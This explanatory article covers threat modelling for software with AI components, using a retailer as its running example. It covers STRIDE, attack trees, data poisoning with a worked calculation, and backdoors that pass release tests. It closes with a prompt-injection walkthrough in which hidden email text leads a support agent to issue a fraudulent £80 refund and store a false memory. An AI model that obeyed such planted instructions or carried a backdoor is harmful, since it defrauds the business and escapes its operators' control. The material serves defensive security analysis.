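# Threat modelling for AI systems across the software development lifecycle

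## What a threat model is and how software with AI parts is built

Threat modelling is the practice of drawing a system, listing what an attacker could do to harm it, and deciding how to respond to each threat. The resulting description of the system, list of threats and planned responses make up the threat model. Teams usually start at the design stage, because changing a drawing takes less work than changing a product that customers already run. Two of the best-known methods date from the 1990s. The attack tree, which has its roots in work from the start of that decade, breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that lead to it. STRIDE, which came out of Microsoft in 1999, is a checklist of six threat types.

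Many products now contain a model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some contain an agent, a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. How much of the older practice still applies is disputed. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls traditional methods such as STRIDE insufficient for the risks of generative AI. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) holds that the basic questions of the practice are not tied to any particular technology. Both could be right, since those questions are broader than the checklists used in traditional methods.

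### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran the threat modelling part of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, worked on the phrasing of the questions between 2006 and 2014 and arrived at these:

- "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, often with a drawing.
- "What can go wrong?" Here it looks for threats.
- "What are we going to do about it?" Each threat needs a response, even if the response is to live with it.
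- "Did we do a good job?" At the end the team looks back over its own work.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, lists the same four questions under *What is threat modeling?*, except that the last is whether the job was "good enough".

The wording of the questions matters. Shostack argues that a team that asks what it is *building* tends to reopen decisions it made long ago, while one that asks what it is *working on* looks at the part it can still change easily. Asking "What can go wrong?" allows people to take part who would otherwise argue over what counts as a threat. "What are we going to do about it?" allows for answers other than a repair: a team can reduce a risk, eliminate it, pass it to someone else or accept it. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) ranked the practical choices: redesign first, then a standard defence such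 as an access control list, then a home-made defence (with caution), and acceptance last.

Nobody has a good way to answer the fourth question. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues wrote in *Threat Modeling* (2006) that no well-established measure of a threat model's quality existed. In *ThreMoLIA* (2025), Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov still found no agreed benchmark. A team can check that it drew a diagram, found some threats, filed them as bugs and fixed the bugs, but it can't learn from those checks what it missed.

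### Drawing the system

For the first question teams often draw a data-flow diagram. It has four kinds of element:

- an external entity is anything outside the team's control, such as a person or another company's system;
- a process is running code;
- a data store is data at rest, such as a file or a database;
- a data flow is an arrow that shows data moving between the other elements.

Shostack explains that Microsoft chose these diagrams because engineers grasp them quickly and because many attacks travel with the data. A typical diagram had between 10 and 150 elements.

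For security work, Microsoft added the trust boundary, a dotted line where data or control passes between parties that the team trusts to different degrees. In Shostack's version, the code on each side runs with different privileges. Hernan and colleagues use the line to mark where you do not trust what is on the other side, and they acknowledge that these lines are the most subjective part of the diagram. They also give rules for spotting a bad diagram. Data cannot appear from nowhere or vanish, so every data store needs a writer and a reader. A process has to carry data from a person to a disk, because it cannot get there by itself. A team should not draw both sides of a trust boundary in full detail, because this implies that the attacker will use the software on the far side as its designers intended.

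For example, a retailer's support website lets a customer log in, look up an order and ask for a refund. Its diagram has one external entity (the customer), one process (the web application), one data store (the order database) and four data flows: the customer's requests to the application, the pages it sends back, the application's queries and updates to the database, and the records the database returns. The only trust boundary is between the customer and the application, and the requests and pages cross it. The diagram leaves out the customer's browser, as the third rule suggests, because whoever uses the customer's computer can send the retailer anything.

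### STRIDE, and STRIDE per element

Kohnfelder and Garg's *The threats to our products* introduced STRIDE to Microsoft's product teams on 1 April 1999. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper appeared in an internal journal and was not public for over a decade. This may help explain why Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues date the method to 2008.

Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish three words that people often use interchangeably. A threat is any occurrence, malicious or not, that could have an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is the feature of the system that makes the threat possible. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. On the retailer's site, a stranger reading someone's order is a threat, the application's failure to check who is asking is a vulnerability, and typing in other people's order numbers is an attack.

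Each letter in STRIDE stands for the loss of a property that a secure system should have. The definitions below follow *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), and the examples come from the retailer.

| Threat | Property lost | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger logs in as the customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code | Someone alters an order in the database |
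| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | A customer claims never to have asked for a refund |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to it | One customer reads another's order |
| Denial of service | Availability | Stopping or slowing the service | A flood of requests takes the site down |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities without permission | A customer runs commands as an administrator |

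At first Microsoft's teams had the list and no procedure for using it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a blog post from 2007, describes meetings in which people went round the diagram trying out each letter on each part. Then the teams noticed that some letters make no sense for some elements. A database holds data and runs at no privilege level, so nobody can elevate its privileges. A person can lie about who they are or about what they did, but "tampering with a customer" means nothing useful. Out of this came STRIDE per element:

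- external entities get S and R;
- processes get all six;
- data stores get T, I and D, and also R if they hold logs, because an attacker who wants to deny an action has a reason to attack the record of it;
- data flows get T, I and D.

Shostack traces the table to an unpublished analysis of reported vulnerabilities by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard. He does not claim that the table applies everywhere. It concentrates on the faults for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expected other organisations to replace or extend it. This matters when someone criticises STRIDE for overlooking a threat to a model, because the table was based on faults in mid-2000s Microsoft products.

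Applied to the retailer, the rule gives this:

| Element | Kind | Letters | Candidate threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | External entity | S, R | 2 |
| Web application | Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | 6 |
| Order database | Data store | T, I, D | 3 |
| Four data flows | Data flow | T, I, D for each | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Total | | | 23 |

These 23 are candidates to examine, and the team may decide that several do not matter. The two flows between application and database, for instance, lie inside the trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues report that a strict theorist would skip such flows, but a practitioner would examine them because a database sometimes moves to another machine after the diagram is finished. They advise spending effort in proportion to exposure.

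The number of candidate threats grows quickly with the size of the system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues diagrammed a real business system with 10 processes, three of which contained language models, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The same rule gives 60 + 21 + 81 + 4 = 166 candidate threats for this system. Working through all of them would still not prove the whole system safe, because parts that are each safe against spoofing may not be safe once they are connected. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that threats often appear when one system connects to another.

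### From a candidate to a fix

The first threat is information disclosure on the flow of pages back to the customer. The pages carry a name, an address and a list of purchases across the internet, where someone on the path could read them. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) covers nearly the same case and says that if a team cares whether an attacker can see data on its way from web server to browser, it has to respond with a confidentiality technique, such as encryption or access control. The retailer therefore serves the site only over encrypted connections.

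Encrypting the connection does not prevent information disclosure by the application itself. Suppose a customer logs in to their own account and changes the order number in the web address. If the application returns any order whose number appears in the address, it will send the customer a stranger's purchases over an encrypted connection. To prevent this, the application has to check that the order belongs to the customer's account before returning it. A team that listed encryption as the only defence against information disclosure for the whole site would miss this threat.

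Repudiation by the customer is more awkward to fix, because the fix adds candidate threats. A customer may ask for a refund, receive it, and later deny having asked. To guard against this, the retailer logs every request with the account and the time, and the team then has to add the log to the diagram. A data store that holds logs has four candidate threats (T, R, I and D), and the new flow from the application to the log has three more, so the total rises from 23 to 30. The total rises again when the team adds whoever reads the log.

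The last example shows a limit of the rule. Someone considering "tampering" on the flow of customer requests will think of an attacker altering a request on its way, but may not think of someone sending a genuine request twice. Hernan and colleagues missed this attack when they went through every element of an invented sales-reporting system. They found it only when they turned to a prepared list of known attacks on data flows and saw that a salesperson could submit the same figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. They fixed the problem by giving each file a unique, effectively random number, though the business still had to decide whether that was enough protection. The retailer can likewise number its refund requests and refuse any request whose number it has already seen.

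So the rule gives only a type of threat, and someone has to know which attacks belong to it. An engineer who has never heard of data poisoning (changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants) can write "tampering" beside a store of training data and imagine nothing worse than a corrupted file.

### Attack trees

STRIDE per element covers a diagram broadly, while an attack tree examines one goal in depth. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches below, then breaks down each branch in the same way until the leaves are concrete actions. The attacker needs to achieve only one child of an OR node, but every child of an AND node.

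For the retailer, the root might be "read another customer's order". The nodes under it, joined by OR, are logging in as that customer, requesting the order by number when the application fails to check permission, bribing an employee, and copying the database. Logging in as the customer is an AND node because the attacker needs both the account name and the password.

Values on the leaves then pass upwards. If each leaf has a cost to the attacker, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child and an AND node costs the sum of its children:

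cost(OR) = min(cost of each child)

cost(AND) = sum(cost of each child)

Schneier illustrates this with made-up prices for opening a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, at $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes threatening that person, at $60,000. The owner has made bribery $60,000 more expensive but raised the attacker's cost by only $40,000. A flat list of threats doesn't show that a defence against the cheapest attack can raise the attacker's cost only to the price of the next cheapest one.

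*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, traces attack trees to work by Weiss in 1991 and Amoroso in 1994, who borrowed the idea from reliability engineering, although Schneier usually gets the credit. The survey finds the name in a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues. Researchers have since given the trees several formal meanings, which, according to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), conflict even on what counts as an attack. A number calculated from one team's tree therefore may not be comparable with one from another's.

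### Where the AI steps join

Ordinary software passes through requirements, design, build, test, release and operation. Teams usually repeat these stages in short cycles, working on a few features at a time. A product that contains a trained model goes through the same stages, with extra work in each.

| Stage | Ordinary work | AI steps that join it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Deciding what the software must do | Deciding whether a model suits the problem, and which kind |
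| Design | Laying out the parts and their connections | Choosing where training data will come from |
| Build | Writing code | Collecting, cleaning and labelling data; training a model or fine-tuning one |
| Test | Checking the code against the requirements | Evaluating the model on data held back from training |
| Release | Putting a new version in front of users | Storing the model artefact; deploying it |
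| Operation | Running and maintaining the product | Monitoring the model; retraining it |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset for a narrower job. The model artefact is the file or files that hold the trained model, which the product loads to run it.

Research papers divide the AI work in slightly different ways. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, DeLine and colleagues, 2019), a study of software teams at Microsoft, uses a workflow of nine stages. *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2022) groups these into five data stages (model requirements, collection, cleaning, labelling and feature engineering, which is the choice of informative inputs) and four model stages (training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring). The 2019 study reports that the Microsoft teams had merged this work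 into the development routines they already used, which is some reason to expect threat modelling to reach the AI steps through the same routines.

Storing the artefact deserves its own place in a threat model, although it is not one of the nine stages. The file is a data store because training writes it and deployment reads it, and anyone who can replace it can change which model is deployed.

The four diagram elements can represent all this fairly well. Training data sit in a data store, and training and the running model are both processes. But diagrams tend to omit the outside sources of data. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Software Engineering* (2025) lists logs, databases and external interfaces as ordinary sources, and the engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) could send labelling out to crowdworkers. Each of these is an external entity with a trust boundary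 in front of it, and a diagram that begins with "training data" already in the store leaves them all out. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* illustrates this with three sketches that match except on the right, which shows where the training data come from. In the sketch of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist material from Twitter, no step checks the quality of the incoming data.

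Adding AI to software changes the operation stage the most. Unlike ordinary code, a model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the data it receives drift away from the data it learned from, so teams monitor and retrain it. According to *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, a new version typically has to beat the one in production on held-back data. The team may then release it to a growing share of users and keep a record of the change in case they need to undo it. Data from users may also end up in the next round of training, which adds a data flow from the least trusted part of the diagram to one of the most sensitive.

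Retraining also weakens the older method's assumption, found in the Microsoft post from 2007, that the threats to a given design are fixed. The diagram and the list of candidate threats stay the same after retraining, but the process inside one of the circles behaves differently, so an answer that held for last month's model may not hold for this one.

### The delivery pipeline

The delivery pipeline is the series of automated steps that build, test, package and release software or models. Engineers also call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), published by the US standards institute NIST, treats these steps as part of the software supply chain, which covers every activity from writing the source code to delivering the application. An attacker can add,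 remove or subvert a step, or steal the build system's credentials and use them to sign malicious software. The compromised software then reaches users through the same channel as a legitimate update.

None of the retailer's 23 candidates covers this directly. The diagram shows the running website but not the pipeline that produced the web application. An attacker who alters the build step changes the application before the customer, the database or any of the four flows is involved. The pipeline needs its own diagram, with the code repository and the package registry as data stores and the build and test steps as processes. A model that the retailer trains or downloads passes through much the same steps, and coding agents now carry out some of them.

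### What different kinds of evidence can show

Suppose the retailer adds a language model that reads support messages and can approve refunds. Someone warns that a customer could write a message that the model follows as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. How seriously the retailer should take the warning depends on the evidence for it.

Design analysis can trace a path in the diagram from the message through the model to the money. This shows that harm is possible, but not whether the model would follow the message's instructions. An attack experiment can test this by sending a few hundred such messages and counting the refunds, though the result applies only to that model under those conditions and becomes outdated as models change. An incident report establishes that the harm happened to somebody. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that it hasn't happened, since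 companies do not publish everything that goes wrong. Counts of incidents such as malicious packages give a sense of scale, but they include only what people looked for and found.

The retailer can use official guidance to learn what public bodies expect of it and at which stage of development. The guidance reflects expert agreement, which does not prove that the measures work. To choose a method, the retailer can use case studies and comparisons. A case study records what a threat model found in one real system and how much labour it took. A comparison applies several methods to the same system and measures coverage, the share of a known list of threats that each method identifies, so its value depends on the quality of that list. Surveys and interviews can show whether teams like the retailer's do any of this, though they rely on what people say they do.

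## Design analysis: training data and models

The retailer now wants its website to answer support questions, such as whether a customer can return an opened box. It downloads a language model from a model hub, a website where other organisations publish trained models, and fine-tunes it on old support tickets. Each ticket contains a customer's question and the staff reply. The model only writes answers, and it has no tools and cannot approve refunds.

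### The diagram with a model in it

The team adds five elements to the diagram: the model hub (an external entity), an archive of old tickets (a data store), the training job that fine-tunes the model (a process), a model store that holds the fine-tuned model (a data store), and an inference service that runs it (a process). Seven new flows connect them to each other and to the web application.

| From | To | What the flow carries |
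|---|---|---|
| Web application | Ticket archive | New tickets |
| Ticket archive | Training job | Tickets to train on |
| Model hub | Training job | The downloaded model |
| Training job | Model store | The fine-tuned model |
| Model store | Inference service | The model to run |
| Web application | Inference service | A customer's question |
| Inference service | Web application | The model's answer |

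STRIDE per element then gives these new candidates:

| New elements | Letters | Candidate threats |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | S, R | 2 |
| Training job and inference service | All six for each | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Ticket archive and model store | T, I, D for each | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Seven data flows | T, I, D for each | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| Total | | 41 |

With the 23 from the original diagram, the total is 64. That total leaves out the refund log, which would add seven, and the support staff, who write the replies and would be another external entity.

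One of the 41 threats is tampering with the ticket archive. An engineer who knows nothing about machine learning can find this threat and respond sensibly, by limiting who can write to the archive and by keeping backups. But the engineer can't tell from the letter T how much depends on the archive. Altering a row in the order database makes one order wrong, whereas the training job may learn from a few altered tickets and produce a model that answers every customer. Engineers would have to run experiments to find out how few altered tickets are enough to affect the model, because the diagram doesn't show this.

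The engineer may also overlook customers as possible attackers, because "tampering" suggests someone who breaks in and edits a file. A customer can put text into the archive by opening a ticket. Access control will not stop this, because the retailer wants customers to open tickets.

Analysis of information disclosure by the inference service has a similar gap. Most engineers will think of an answer going to the wrong customer, but fewer will consider that the model could repeat part of an old ticket to anyone who asks the right question.

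### Six attacks on data and models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data. Researchers in the field have named the threats that the engineer is likely to miss.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Where it falls on the retailer's diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Changes training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants | The ticket archive and the flows into and out of it |
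| Backdoor | Plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger | Planted in the archive, training job, model hub or model store; set off by a customer's question |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model handles it wrongly | The flow of questions to the inference service |
| Model extraction | Sends queries until the answers are enough to build a working copy of the model | The flows of questions and answers |
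| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from what the model returns | The flow of answers |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | The flow of answers |

Poisoning and backdoors overlap, because poisoned data are one way to plant a backdoor. Other ways include directly changing a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and fine-tuning the model further. *Poison AI Model*, an entry in the D3FEND catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers both. The model that the retailer downloads could therefore contain a backdoor before the training job reads any tickets.

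Poisoning attacks also differ in their aims. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) separates targeted poisoning, which makes a model mishandle particular inputs, from indiscriminate poisoning, which ruins the data in general. In its targeted example, an attacker submits a legitimate antivirus program as malware, so that a detector trained on such submissions learns to flag it. In its indiscriminate example, a company collects oil-futures data from a well-known website, and an attacker breaks into that website and changes the data at will, leaving the company no sign that anything is wrong.

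Attackers can combine extraction and evasion. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team, staff who attack their own company's systems to test them, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. Without touching the code, they queried the model until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used these to make the real model approve resources it should have refused.

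Inversion and membership inference both leak information about training data. Inversion might recover a customer's address from an old ticket, while membership inference only establishes that a ticket was in the archive. This hardly matters if the ticket was about a late parcel, but it could matter a good deal if every ticket in the archive was about a medical device.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

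Poisoning is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem inside it. The attacker chooses the false data, but the training job then chooses the model, and the attacker has to anticipate what it will choose. In plain notation:

choose P, with at most k tickets, to minimise A(w\*)

where w\* = the w that minimises L(w, D + P)

D is the set of genuine tickets and P is the set of tickets the attacker adds. The model's weights are w. L is the training error, which measures how badly the model reproduces the replies in its tickets. A is the attacker's measure of failure, which is small when the model behaves as the attacker wants.

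A toy case shows how the two levels interact. Suppose a model learns a single number, the length of the return period in days, and training minimises the squared error over all tickets. The number that does this is the average. The archive has 100 genuine tickets, and each gives 30 days. An attacker who wants the model to say 60 days and can add only five tickets should write 660 days in each:

(100 × 30 + 5 × 660) / 105 = 60

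If the retailer rejects any ticket that gives more than 90 days, five tickets at that limit raise the average only to about 33 days. The attacker needs 100 of them to reach 60, so this crude check increases the number of tickets required twentyfold.

Language models are harder both to attack and to defend. They can have billions of weights, no formula gives w\* directly, and the attacker usually does not know D, so they have to experiment on a substitute. Defence is harder because an attack can affect only answers to questions about one product, which a check on averages would not detect.

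Changing A gives the other kinds of poisoning. For indiscriminate poisoning, A falls as the model's error on ordinary questions rises. For a backdoor, A has two parts:

A(w\*) = error against the attacker's answer when the trigger is present + error against the correct answer when it is absent

Backdoors are hard to find by testing. A backdoored model can pass the usual release test on held-out data because the attacker also wants it to do well on ordinary questions.

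### Microsoft's guidance of 2019

Marshall and colleagues wrote their November 2019 guidance to supplement Microsoft's existing threat modelling in security design reviews. They tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and the data provider. At the time, they considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because it had no standard detections or repairs and teams depended on unvetted public datasets. Under this guidance, the retailer has to assume that its ticket archive is compromised, even though it stores the archive on its own machines.

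The first part of the guidance consists largely of review questions. Some of them are easy to answer for the retailer, and the answers are not reassuring:

- "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" The retailer wouldn't, unless it measures how the tickets change from day to day.
- "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" Yes. Customers write half of every ticket.
- Can the team go back to an earlier model and retrain? Only if the model store keeps old versions and the archive records when each ticket arrived.
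- Does the model return raw confidence scores? It returns only text, which takes away one aid to extraction and inversion.

In the longer second part, Marshall and colleagues describe eleven threats and possible defences. For each they give a "traditional parallel", the ordinary security problem it most resembles, and for most of them a severity. These are the entries for the six attacks above:

| Attack | Traditional parallel | Severity |
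|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | A trojaned host that lets the attacker stay on the network | Critical |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Denial of service by a logged-in user against a valuable asset | Important |
| Backdoor planted by an outside training provider | A compromised security dependency, update mechanism or certificate authority | Critical |
| Evasion towards a chosen result | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
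| Evasion towards any wrong result | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Model extraction | Read-only tampering, or disclosure of valuable information | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise moderate |
| Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important, or critical if the data are sensitive or personal |
| Membership inference | A data privacy problem | None, because privacy staff would handle it |

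The parallels let a security engineer judge how urgent an unfamiliar attack is. Some are weak, and Marshall and colleagues put a question mark after the one for extraction. They are also a poor guide to repair. An engineer can wipe a trojaned host and reinstall it from a clean copy, but a poisoned model may have no clean copy, because making one requires knowing which tickets to leave out of the training data.

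The last of the eleven threats is an ordinary attack on the software the model runs on. Marshall and colleagues judged that this was still easier than attacking the learning itself, so they wanted teams to continue all their existing security work.

Their list now looks dated in one respect, since it omits prompt injection. The closest entry is "neural net reprogramming", in which someone uses a crafted query to make a system do a task its creator did not intend. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack raised a different problem, that so many review questions imply that a security adviser leads the work just before launch. He suggested putting them in the future tense ("how will you know?") and added a question about what the team will do each time it takes on a new data source. STRIDE-AI later extended the guidance by defining the security properties at stake,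 and the American bodies NIST and MITRE keep newer and longer lists of attacks.

### STRIDE-AI

In 2021 Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, kept the six letters of STRIDE but applied them to assets instead of diagram elements. An asset is anything valuable that the team uses or produces at some stage of a model's life. For the retailer's tickets, the method works like this:

1. List the assets at each stage, from requirements and data management through learning, tuning and deployment to maintenance. The tickets with their replies are "labelled data", an asset of the learning stage.
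2. Write down how each asset can fail. Labelled data fail when someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. For the retailer, the staff reply is the label.
3. Decide which security properties a failure would violate. For labelled data these are authenticity and integrity.
4. Read off the matching STRIDE threats, here spoofing and tampering.
5. Work out with the developers what would have to be true for each threat to happen.

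For the third step, Mauri and Damiani redefine the six properties for models:

| Property | Threat | Definition for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | Others can verify that the model produced the output |
| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information used or produced during the model's life |
| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output |
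| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model exposes nothing except its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Authorisation | Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can send inputs and receive the outputs |

Availability changes the most. The retailer's inference service could reply within a second and still count as unavailable if its replies were useless. Indiscriminate poisoning is therefore a form of denial of service. The definition of integrity is less helpful because it covers changes by *unauthorised* parties. The retailer authorises its customers to open tickets, so a customer who poisons the archive by doing so does not violate integrity as Mauri and Damiani define it.

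They also define confidentiality formally. Let f be the training set, e one ticket in it and r a random ticket. Let F be a model trained on f, and F′ a model trained on f − {e} + {r}, which replaces e with r. The training set is confidential if someone who observes F can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′. Membership inference works when the two models differ enough to tell apart. A model that answered each question by returning the most similar old ticket would fail completely, because each answer would disclose a ticket from the training set.

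*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) extends STRIDE to models and artefacts, and takes the second step from failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering technique. The owners of each asset list what it is for, other staff list the defects that would stop it doing that, and security analysts match the defects to threats. The guiding questions include what the asset must not do and what has gone wrong with it before. The analysis therefore also covers failures without an attacker, such as a dataset that represents its subject badly.

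Both papers test the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for a solar energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to data loggers, which sign them. The company's platform then labels the readings and sends them to a separate platform for training. Mauri and Damiani drew a small attack tree for tampering with the training data, with one branch for adding false readings and another for changing the labels on genuine readings. The signatures let them delete the first branch but not the second, because the labels are added after the loggers have signed. A team that knew the data were signed, but not at what stage, could easily have deleted both branches.

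Mauri and Damiani then scored the threats with DREAD, an older scheme that rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering averaged 4.4 out of 10 and spoofing 4.0, both "medium". These scores are weak evidence, because Mauri and Damiani warn that DREAD ratings are subjective and inconsistent, and that experts no longer recommend using them alone.

The method does not cover how to choose controls. The abstract of the 2021 paper says that the paper gives guidance on selecting them, but the conclusion treats selection as out of scope and says that no suitable set of controls for machine learning exists. The retailer would have to take controls from other sources, for example the daily checks for unusual training data that Marshall and colleagues suggest.

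The lookup table for the third and fourth steps omits integrity from the properties of raw data, so an analyst who followed it literally would not consider tampering with that data. Mauri and Damiani include integrity anyway in the solar case, apparently on their own judgement.

### The NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

Unlike STRIDE-AI, which starts from the team's assets, the best-known public lists start from attackers' actions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, access and knowledge.

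The index separates predictive AI, such as a classifier, from generative AI, such as the retailer's model. Evasion and model extraction appear only under predictive AI, and prompt injection only under generative AI. Backdoor poisoning and membership inference appear under both. Model inversion has no entry by that name, and the nearest entries are "reconstruction" for predictive systems and "data extraction" for generative ones. The retailer should read both halves of the index, because the generative half has no entry for someone copying its model. It should also check any identifier it copies from the index, because since June 2025 the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error in the index.

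MITRE's list, ATLAS, covers an attack from start to finish. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both consist of tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each point, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. In release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics link to a tactic in ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model or poisoning the target. An attacker who wants the retailer's model would still have to take many ordinary steps first, such as stealing a password or moving between machines, and the older defences apply to all of them.

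Where STRIDE has the one word "tampering" for the ticket archive, ATLAS has several techniques. D3FEND repeats their definitions:

- MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* covers changes to the data or their labels that plant a weakness for later use. Some of these attacks leave the labels alone.
- MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers bad data released in public for others to pick up. It could reach the retailer through whoever trained the model on the hub.
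- MITRE D3FEND's *Data* covers compromised data suppliers, including outside firms that label private datasets.
- MITRE D3FEND's *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers damage meant to make a dataset less useful and waste its owner's time on corrections.

ATLAS is growing fast, from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to about 101 in the May 2026 release, according to the training company CyberDefenders. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now publishes monthly releases and that much of the new material concerns language models and agents. This growth does not mean that more attacks are happening. Each technique now has a maturity label that shows how much evidence there is for it. The weakest label, "Feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting, and the stronger labels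 are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". A small retailer could reasonably start with the techniques marked "Realized".

| | STRIDE-AI | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The team's assets | Classes of attack | The attacker's aims |
| Latest version | 2022 | March 2025 | Release 2026.07 |
| Failures without an attacker | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Controls | Left to later work | Mitigations and their limits | Mitigations |

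In 2022 Mauri and Damiani criticised catalogues like ATLAS as static. Monthly releases address most of that criticism, although a catalogue of known attacks still can't include one that nobody has tried. The approaches also work well together, because the retailer can use the diagram or the asset list to decide where to look and the catalogues to work out what "tampering" could mean there.

### Is untrusted training data an ordinary trust boundary?

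Shostack was puzzled by a heading in Microsoft's guidance about changing the way you view trust boundaries. He read the advice as telling teams to consider where training data come from and to notice the trust boundaries there. He could not see why this required a change of view rather than just keeping track of all the boundaries. He thought the question about user-supplied inputs amounted to asking whether the team had drawn a data-flow diagram that included its training data.

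A companion document from Microsoft gives an example of evasion in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal, and says that this takes no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed. He argued that the attacker still needs permission to write the altered image back to the hospital's image store, and that altering it is tampering in the ordinary sense.

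The retailer's diagram mostly supports his view. The hub sits behind a new trust boundary, customers were behind one from the start, and both boundaries are ordinary. STRIDE per element identified tampering as a threat to every data store and data flow that a poisoner would use. If a team overlooks the archive, its diagram is flawed, and a new method would not help much.

A team can draw every boundary correctly and still underestimate the threat. Shostack concedes part of this, saying he would not expect analysts using STRIDE to find attacks like the one on the X-ray without special training. There are three things to consider for poisoning.

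The effect reaches everyone, as it would if an attacker altered the source code of the retailer's website. But only developers, or someone who has broken into their systems, can alter the code, whereas anyone with an account can add to the tickets that shape the model. Mauri and Damiani go further and say that conventional software has no such route, because it doesn't learn from training data.

Poisoned training data is harder to detect than a change to a program's code, which a developer can see by comparing two versions line by line. A poisoned ticket can look like any other ticket, and a developer cannot tell what the model learned from it by reading the model's weights. MITRE D3FEND notes that the planted weakness may not be easy to detect. If the attacker used a trigger, nobody will see any odd behaviour until someone sends the trigger.

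Undoing the damage is harder still. The retailer can correct an altered order from a backup in minutes, but to repair the model it has to find and remove the bad tickets and retrain, or go back to a version from before the poisoning began. It can't identify that version if it can't tell when the first bad ticket arrived.

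## Design analysis: agents

Until now the retailer's model has only written answers, so a bad answer could do harm only if it disclosed information or someone believed it. The retailer now turns the model into an agent that handles incoming email. The agent can read the support mailbox, look up orders, send replies, keep notes in a memory for later conversations, and call a refund tool. To save time, the team lets it use the support staff's account.

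The agent has two main parts, the model and an ordinary program called the agent program. The model still runs in the inference service, where it takes text as input and returns text. The agent program gathers the input text, sends it to the model, reads the reply and calls a tool if the reply contains a tool request.

### From an email to a refund

An attacker buys headphones for £80, keeps them, and emails the retailer to ask for its returns address. Below the question, in white text on a white background, the attacker writes that the returns team has already received the headphones. The attacker also tells the assistant to refund the order at once and to remember that this customer's returns need no inspection.

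| Step | What happens | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email arrives in the support mailbox | From the internet into the retailer's systems |
| 2 | The agent program copies the email into the model's input, beside the retailer's own instructions | From data to possible instructions |
| 3 | The model replies with a request to refund the order | None, but the request now looks like the agent's own |
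| 4 | The agent program calls the refund tool with the staff account | From someone who cannot issue refunds to a process that can |
| 5 | The refund tool tells the payment provider to pay £80 | From the retailer to an outside company |
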